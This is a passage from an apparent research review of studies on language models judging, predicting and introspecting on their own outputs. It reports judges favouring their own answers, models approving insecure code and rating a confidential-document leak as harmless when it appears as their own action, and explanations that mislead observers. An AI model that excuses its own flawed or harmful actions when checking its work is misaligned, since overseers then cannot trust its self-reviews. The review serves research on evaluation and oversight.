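In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In one test they asked the model which summary was better, and in another they asked which one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

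The models also tended to favor their own summaries. If two models agreed about quality, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries would add up to 1, but in this study the total was higher. However, swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tested whether recognition leads to preference by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. This makes it less likely that the link was a side effect of the recognition training,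 but recognition and preference could still have a common cause.

Familiarity is an obvious candidate. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposes that judges favour text with low perplexity, which means text they find easy to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_W(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $P_W$ is the probability that a model with weights $W$ gives to each token. Most of the judges in that study gave better verdicts to text with lower perplexity. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, since it writes by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability. On this account the judge need not recognise the author at all. Somebody else's text would benefit just as much if it were equally predictable.

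A model can measure how familiar a text is to it, and an outside judge can't, because a judge with other weights would compute a different perplexity for the same text. Among a model's own answers, a low probability can point to a mistake, as Ferdous found with photographs of food. But when the model compares its answer with someone else's, familiarity mostly indicates who wrote each one. If a model has wrongly learned that the treaty dates from 1479, its own sentence giving 1479 will be more predictable to it than a historian's sentence giving 1494, and if it judges by familiarity it will pick the wrong one.

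Familiarity probably does not fully explain why judges favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted outputs by how predictable each judge found them. Within the most predictable quarter, judges still favoured their own answers to programming problems, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no favouritism). On medical questions the ratio was only 1.03. The researchers also asked the judges which outputs they had written. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own outputs and clearly lower when they did not. However, judges may be more likely to claim outputs they think are good, so this difference does not show that recognition came first.

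### How much of the preference is favouritism

A model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models took part in medical conversations and then ranked the conversations, including their own. As Claude Opus's conversations improved, the share of competing conversations that it ranked below its own rose from 51.6% to 88.4%. Opus still scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did. As a group, however, the eight models ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did.

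*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a judge's bias as the share of comparisons in which it preferred its own response, minus the share in which a panel of three other models preferred that response. Qwen 2.5 72B showed a slight bias against its own responses. It preferred them to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, while the panel preferred them in 54.5%. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, exceeded the panel's figure by 41.7 percentage points.

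Style seems to account for some of the excess. When another model rewrote both responses in the same style, the excess fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B not yet trained as an assistant.

Subtracting an outside standard still leaves favouritism mixed up with incompetence. A tiny model that cannot tell good answers from bad will vote for itself about half the time, even if it deserves almost no votes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the rival's, and asked again. With $o_J$ for the judge's own answer, $o_K$ for the third model's and $o_R$ for the rival's,

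$$\Delta = P(\text{vote for } o_J \text{ over } o_R) - P(\text{vote for } o_K \text{ over } o_R).$$

A judge that is merely confused will often vote for inferior answers, whoever wrote them, so $\Delta$ will be close to zero. $\Delta$ is positive only if the judge votes for inferior answers more often when it wrote them itself.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons. It removed 89.6% of the self-preference those methods had measured, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias.

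| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | $\Delta$, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, general requests | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, maths problems | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen's verdicts were effectively random. On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues used, the result reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends somewhat on GPT-5's judgments.

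The preference that survived was strongest on exam questions and among larger models. Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models, but they averaged over all questions, while Roytburg and colleagues looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was inferior. Strong models seldom give inferior answers, and on the exam questions Qwen 2.5 72B gave 50 while the 3-billion-parameter version gave 173. A strong judge can therefore clearly favour its few inferior answers and still look nearly unbiased on average.

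Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the preference to the judges' uncertainty. The control shows only that this part does not depend on who wrote the answer. Some of it could come from confident mistakes that many models share. The uncertainty in the judges' votes was similar for their own answers and other models' answers (the correlation was 0.85), which is consistent with the researchers' explanation but far from proves it.

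Mistakes about the right answer might also explain the remaining 10.4%. A judge that mistakes B for the right answer to an exam question would be more likely to vote for its own B than for another model's equally wrong D. The researchers tested something close to this by keeping only the cases in which both models had given the same wrong answer. The results were less precise but agreed with the main ones, so such mistakes probably do not explain the whole 10.4%.

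Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. After the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, judges rated their own selections 0.003 points higher on average.

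That figure leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. An analysis of all ten also found no significant preference on average, but the judges differed considerably, so a few may still favour their own output and others may mark it down.

Favouritism, where it exists, is hard to remove without also changing votes that were justified. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to stop it from preferring its own summaries. Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the votes that outside judges considered unjustified, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes that those judges agreed with.

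### The same output in the model's own turn

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) kept the output the same and varied where it appeared in the conversation. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly on computer code and on actions such as forwarding an email. In the baseline, the model rated an output presented in the user's message in a fresh context. In the second condition, the output was in the assistant's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the output and rated it in the same turn.

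The models were more lenient when the output appeared in their own turn. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh context, its scores separated patches that passed the project's tests from those that failed, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in the same turn. Scores rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. A uniform rise would have left the AUC unchanged, so GPT-5 had become worse at telling good code from bad as well as more lenient.

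In other tests, the researchers planted comments in code that invited the model to introduce security flaws, and kept the cases where it did. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared in its own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

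To test whether the format alone caused the bias, Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's outputs in the same arrangements. The bias was strongest when the model had written the output itself. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUC of 0.99 in both arrangements when it rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own. When the models rated essays by other authors, seven of the ten were harsher on average if the essay appeared in their own turn.

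This bias does not require the model to remember writing the text, and in the previous-turn arrangement the researchers inserted the patch themselves. The model's weights make its own words predictable to it, and the position of those words in the assistant's turn marks them as its own. Together, these cues would be enough to produce the bias, although Khullar and colleagues did not establish the mechanism.

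Before using a model as a judge, developers often test it on a fixed set of outputs written by other models or by people. The bias may hardly appear in these tests.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models were much more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's message, even if they had not chosen it. The researchers gave six open models multiple-choice exam questions, placed each of the four options in one of the two positions, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 15.8 points when measured with P(True), 18.1 points when the models gave a percentage, and 26.8 points when they gave a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

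Because only one of the four options can be right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the options were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn. Moving the answer to the user's message therefore reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it. A simple tendency to please the user can't explain the difference, because it would raise confidence in the user's answer.

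The percentage question used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may have added to the effect of position. The researchers also measured calibration, not AUC, so the models may have ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well in either position.

These results appear to conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues, whose models mostly stopped being lenient when someone else had written the output. The length of the answers may explain the difference. A model can recognize from the many choices in a code patch that it was not the author, but a single-letter answer contains almost no such choices, so its position in the conversation may be the only cue the model has.

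Where an error appears also affects whether a model starts to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in a user's message and in their own output. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, which is roughly the share of errors it could correct in a user's message but left uncorrected in its own text. The average across fourteen open models was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it unprompted.

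### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also showed models insecure code in a fresh context and told each model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale across these conditions. Placing the code in the model's own turn had a much larger effect than these labels did.

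Chae and colleagues found that labels affected judges' ratings. After the blind test, they paired selections of story elements that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model". Ratings were 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale with the first label. Whether the label was true made no significant difference.

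Six of the ten judges scored selections higher than in their blind ratings when the selections were labelled as their own, and lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reliably showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by less when the selection was labelled as its own.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues called their label effect weak compared with the much larger effect of the turn, while Chae and colleagues compared theirs with zero, using 4,800 ratings of closely matched selections. A difference that is easy to detect in Chae and colleagues' design could be mistaken for noise in Khullar and colleagues' design.

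The task probably matters too, because a label can affect a rating more when the text offers less evidence. A judge looking for a security flaw has something definite to find, whereas nobody can prove that one list of story elements is more original than another. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, which give a judge more to assess. The labels raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and a self-label slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Panickssery and colleagues had also found uneven effects in 2024, when swapping the authors' names reversed GPT-4's preference on one set of news summaries but made no clear difference on another.

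The models in the two studies also differed, and neither study combined labels with a change of turn, so we can only guess at the effect of the task. A simple way to check would be to put Chae and colleagues' labels on code that passes or fails its tests.

One difference between the effects is whether the true author matters. The label had the same influence whoever the author was, so a judge needs only to read it to be influenced. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found was strongest when the model was the true author, which suggests that it depends partly on the model's own weights.

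### Whether the original context helps

A model judging its answer in the original conversation has all the information that a copy in a fresh context has, and more, so it should do at least as well if it uses the extra information properly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does when the only extra information is its own answer.

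In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. In a second turn, it could change its answer, sometimes after advice from an imaginary second model. Its first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx". Across all the kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice.

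Gemma did more than copy the visible answer. In a much easier task, picking the even one of two numbers, it abandoned the visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its own answer with the wrong one, compared with 8.8% of the time when the answer was its own and correct.

Seeing its own answer should not have made Gemma more confident, because the answer was only a draw from probabilities the model already had. The answer might give new information to another model, but not to Gemma. Without advice, Gemma's confidence was off by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was hidden, and was 0.210 too high when the answer was visible.

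Written reasoning can contain real evidence about how the model reached its answer, but it can also persuade a judge of something false. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge their answers immediately after giving them. The models accepted answers at rates similar to when they acted as outside judges and could see the same reasoning. The rates were quite different when the reasoning was hidden. In that experiment, the reasoning misled the judge whether or not the judge had just written it.

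The case for a fresh context is weaker when a model reviews longer documents. For the planted-error experiment described earlier, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) first reported that a fresh session beat a single review in the original session. That advantage was no longer statistically significant after Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified. A fresh session still did better than a second review in the original session.

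On balance, the original context makes the verdict worse. The clearest evidence is the fall in AUC for GPT-5's code, where a judge with the same weights did worse on the same patch because the patch appeared in the judge's own turn. If the original conversation contains something useful, such as the user's requirements or a doubt the model wrote down, a developer can copy it into a fresh context with the answer, without indicating that the judge wrote the answer.

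## Can a model predict and explain its own behaviour better than an observer can?

A model that knows too little history can misjudge its own answer about the Treaty of Tordesillas, even if it knows itself well. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model about its own behaviour, for example whether its answer to a given prompt would begin with a vowel. The correct reply depends only on the model, and anyone can check it by running the model on the prompt.

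This test is also more likely to show privileged access, because models differ more in how they finish an arbitrary sentence than in which questions they get right. An outside observer can also predict little from how hard the prompt looks.

### Predicting the second letter

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work follows. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as the start of a Wikipedia sentence or a list of animals to continue. In a separate conversation, they asked each model about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. They asked about a property because a model asked to predict its whole answer could just respond to the prompt instead. The models had to reply without written reasoning.

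Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply to that type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For the cross-model control, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

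| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. The lead averaged about 15 percentage points across the two directions. The same average for correctness prediction was about 0.01 in AUC, which is much smaller, though the two measures are not directly comparable. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than the outside model did.

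More data would probably not have closed the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

The models also learned roughly how likely each answer was, although the training examples gave only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. After training, Llama's predictions came fairly close to the full distribution. On the animal prompts, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7. GPT-4o, trained on the record of Llama's behaviour, only reduced the gap to 21.3.

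A model trained to predict its own behaviour might still have memorised a description of itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o trained in this way and trained it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered, but the new examples included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorised description, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often.

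### Running the weights without observing them

The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model may work out in its earlier layers that it would write "Fuji", and then in later layers pick out the "u". If $f_W$ is what a model with weights $W$ writes in response to a prompt $x$, and $g$ is the property in question, the model computes

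$$g(f_W(x)).$$

The model already has $f_W$ and only needs to learn when to apply $g$, whereas an outside model has different weights and must learn a substitute for $f_W$ from examples. This would explain why training helped the models predict their own behaviour so much more, and why their predictions changed when their behaviour did.

Having the right weights gives a model an advantage in simulating its own behaviour, but the simulation involves no self-observation. A copy of the model could run the same simulation and do equally well. Similarly, a diner can predict her order at a restaurant by reading the menu and choosing. She will do better than most of her friends would, without examining her own mind. This is close to Evans's account of how people report their beliefs.

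Some definitions therefore exclude self-simulation. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li says a model has privileged access only if it describes itself better than a second model with equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. That second model can give the first the prompt and read its reply. In the experiment with GPT-4o and Llama, the observer had learned from thousands of past replies but could not request a new one.

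If models predict their own behaviour by simulating themselves, they should fail when the answer is too long to work out before writing the first token. Binder and colleagues found that, even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a response. Training on self-prediction also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks that required a model to coordinate with copies of itself.

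The researchers also found no advantage when they trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would sway their answers, which is more useful to know in practice. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

### A model and its near twin

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so one may seem to have special knowledge of itself only because the other is so unlike it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

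They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in the log-probabilities the model gave the sentences. The prompted measure came from questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If models can consult their own probabilities, model A's prompted preferences should match A's direct preferences better than they match those of a near twin, B. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

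$$r_{AB} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{sim}(A,B) + \gamma\,[A=B],$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between A's prompted preferences and B's direct ones, and $\text{sim}(A,B)$ is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. Introspection predicts a positive $\gamma$, an extra gain when A and B are the same model.

The models showed no such gain. Across 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed at least a little, more similar models matched each other better, and a model matched itself no better than this trend would predict. The same was true when models chose between two next words, even in nonsense text with no right answer. A separate analysis of the largest models gave the same result.

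This is good evidence that a model's lead over a dissimilar observer needs careful interpretation. It is weaker evidence that models cannot report on themselves, because most of the questions were about English, and a model can sensibly call a sentence grammatical even if it would rarely write it. The correlations were also low throughout, never above 0.25 on the grammar task, which left little room for a same-model effect. Finally, Song and colleagues did not train their models, and the models in *Looking Inward* had mostly failed without training too.

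### Learning to explain a computation

In one task from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took a vector from inside Llama 3.1 8B and trained several models to describe the kind of text that activates it, such as names of cities. Each model received the vector as part of its input. Another language model then scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with reference descriptions.

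| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B's vectors | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier release | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation between the two models' activations | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without it | 63.9 |

The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, but the model did no better than its close relatives. The advantage seems to depend on whether the explaining model represents information in the same format as the model it explains. Translating the activations beforehand recovered most of what the larger Llama had lost. An outsider that learns the format can therefore share much of the advantage, which is consistent with the inner-sense account.

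The model's lead over an outside judge was larger in a task about behaviour. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A". They then trained Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen was completely right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen was completely right 8.9% of the time. Self-simulation could explain Qwen's lead over Llama, since Qwen can process the question while disregarding the hint and give the answer it reaches.

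In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found further signs of this in the same task. They trained Qwen3 8B to explain its behaviour using labels collected before training, with a penalty that kept its ordinary answers close to the old ones. Its behaviour still drifted slightly. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every label described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the model drifted further and the effect reversed.

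They also trained a copy of the original Qwen on the drifted model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the drifted model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. The copy had also drifted a little, and it too explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour described in its training labels. A model that explains a similar model by simulating itself will be wrong wherever the two behave differently.

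In another version, all the explanation labels came from Llama and matched Qwen's own labels on only 53% of questions. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, though their accuracy fell to 69%. It seems unlikely that Qwen learned this from the record alone, because the record described Llama.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the model's answer and its explanation share a mechanism. They copied activations from one question into another, at many layers and positions, and measured how far each change shifted the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Much of the computation that produces the answer therefore seems to also produce the explanation.

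A shared mechanism may develop only after the behaviour does. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 invented characters, each with randomly chosen preferences about things like the price and noise of washing machines. They never trained the model to state those preferences. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the preferences it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

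In models whose reports were accurate, the same parts of the network tended to matter for both choosing and reporting. This supports the view that what drives the choices also drives the reports. But it doesn't establish privileged access, because an observer can estimate the same preferences statistically from the choices, as Atkinson and colleagues did to score the reports.

### Explanations that help an observer

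An explanation can also be useful to someone else who wants to predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with an explanation. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. If their accuracy is $a_0$ without it and $a_1$ with it, the normalised gain is

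$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The gain also fell when the substitute explanation came from a stronger model.

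The outsiders were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had explained their own answers and had not studied the model that the observers were trying to predict. The result is good evidence that a model's explanations contain something specific to that model, but an outsider trained on the model's record might have written better ones. Even without such training, the outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

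About 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested frontier models on four tasks, together called Introspect-Bench, without training them to predict themselves. A model had to predict a particular word of its response, predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning, work out which of five similar questions had led to a given response, and write clues to a secret word for a new instance of itself to guess. On average, models did better on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

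The outsiders here had not studied the target's record either, and the comparison used the average of other models rather than the best one. Some of the tasks also give an advantage to any model that can run the right weights. For example, a model can find which question led to a response by checking which question makes that response most probable.

More surprisingly, when GPT-5.2 answered the ethical dilemmas without reasoning, its predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to that later choice than its immediate choices were. Asking for a prediction therefore did more than elicit its immediate answer. Naphade and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen3 32B and found that, at one layer, the request for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text. They suggest that this makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, which would improve its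 prediction without giving it any access to its future decision.

### Edits to ordinary conversations

The strongest evidence against an advantage comes from a study of more varied behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses to mostly real user prompts and tested what caused them. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

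They turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. They then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. Neither model answered new questions about itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the conversation and the proposed edit, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

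Access to activations did not help outsiders either. The researchers gave Opus three kinds of tool for interpreting a model's hidden states, and none improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but their output almost never included the causal link between them. The private information may not be there, or these tools may not be able to extract it.

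### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Training about the target | Outsider | The model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Both sides | Another family | About 15 points |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or follow-up sways it | Both sides | A stronger model from another family | −2 points |
| Song and colleagues | Preferences between sentences or words | None | 20 others, some nearly identical | None beyond similarity |
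| Li and colleagues | Its answer without a hint | Both sides | Another family, same size | 25 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Its judgement, for an observer's use | None | Other families, explaining themselves | 2 to 4 points |
| Naphade and colleagues | Four mixed tasks | None | Average of other models | Positive |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of varied edits | Both sides | Another family, same size | None |

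The most useful comparison is between Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues, because both trained Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. Neither the choice of outsider nor a lack of training can therefore explain why one found a large lead and the other found none. But their tasks were very different. To predict its answer without the hint, Qwen only has to work out a single letter, which it could plausibly do internally. To predict the effect of renaming two parameters, it would have to imagine an edited prompt, work out a long response to it, and estimate how often a particular mistake would appear. If models can't do this internally, they have to rely on general patterns in how models behave, which an outsider can learn equally well.

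Karvonen and colleagues offer two other explanations. Privileged access may be fragile and depend on details of the experiment. Alternatively, because the questions were so varied, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and an advantage might appear only after much more training. Running the same experiment with more data would test the second explanation. Researchers could test self-simulation by keeping the questions the same and varying only the length of the response that the model has to predict.

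Length does not explain every result. Llama had no advantage over an outside observer in predicting whether a hint or follow-up would sway it, but Qwen had a large advantage in predicting its answer without a hint. Llama only had to predict whether it would be swayed, which an observer can partly guess from how hard the question is. Qwen also had to predict its new answer, and its own weights help more with that. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different models.

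Training seems to matter mainly because untrained models rarely use their ability to simulate themselves when someone asks about their behaviour. The studies that found an advantage without training all compared the model with outsiders who knew little about it. On present evidence, a model has a clear advantage when it has learned to answer this kind of question, the behaviour is short, and the outsider would behave differently. We would expect this pattern if models answer by simulating themselves. The temperature experiment described earlier also fits, because a model cannot work out its sampling temperature by running its weights on the prompt.

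### From predicting an answer to judging it

A model that predicts its own answers perfectly may still be unable to tell which are right. It could predict that it will give the wrong date for a treaty as easily as it could predict that it will give the right one. A judge also doesn't need to predict a finished answer, because it is already on the page.

Self-simulation can even make a model a worse judge. Jin and colleagues' results on medical images suggest that a model that checks an answer by working out what it would say tends to approve whatever it said before, including mistakes. The more reliably the model reproduces its behaviour, the fewer mistakes this check can find.

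Some of a model's reports about its behaviour might still help a judge. Llama's predictions showed roughly how its probability was divided among several possible answers, and if two dates were almost equally likely, that may be a reason to doubt the one it gave. An outsider can estimate the same split by asking the model the question repeatedly.

A model's report that its answer depended on a user's hint could also be a useful warning, particularly if nobody can rerun the conversation without the hint. But a hint can lead to a right or wrong answer, so a judge would still need to know whether the hint was correct.

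## Reports on states planted in a model's activations

In ordinary use, a model's internal states follow from its weights and the text, so when the model reports a state correctly, it is hard to tell whether the report came from the state or from the text that produced it. Researchers use concept injection to separate the two. They add something to the model's activations that has no counterpart in the text, then ask the model about it.

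### How the method works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used concept injection on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for "bread", he gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, which left mostly what was specific to bread. Later, while the model processed an unrelated text, he added the vector $v$ to its hidden states at one layer:

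$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The change can affect everything the model computes in higher layers and at later tokens, although the text stays the same.

A copy of the model that read the transcript would have ordinary activations and no way to detect the injection. If $V$ is whether an injection took place and $C$ is the cache, then $I(C; V \mid W, x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is now greater than zero. The experimenter also knows the right answer, which is rarely true for a model's natural states. One weakness is that a vector made from "bread" may also represent other things in the model.

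### Noticing a planted concept

In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because injection makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, and a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can tell from its own text that something is odd.

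Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. None of the standard models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, although 100 trials cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. For a yes-or-no report,

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}),$$

so a hit rate of 20% with no false alarms gives an AUC of 0.60. A "yes" would be very reliable, but a "no" would mean little. If half the trials contained an injection, so would 44% of those on which the model said no.

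To test whether injection just makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. He also tried letting the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming an injection. The success rate was 18%.

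Explaining the experiment to the model beforehand seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the planted concept. A model judging an ordinary answer gets no such explanation.

### Did you mean to say that?

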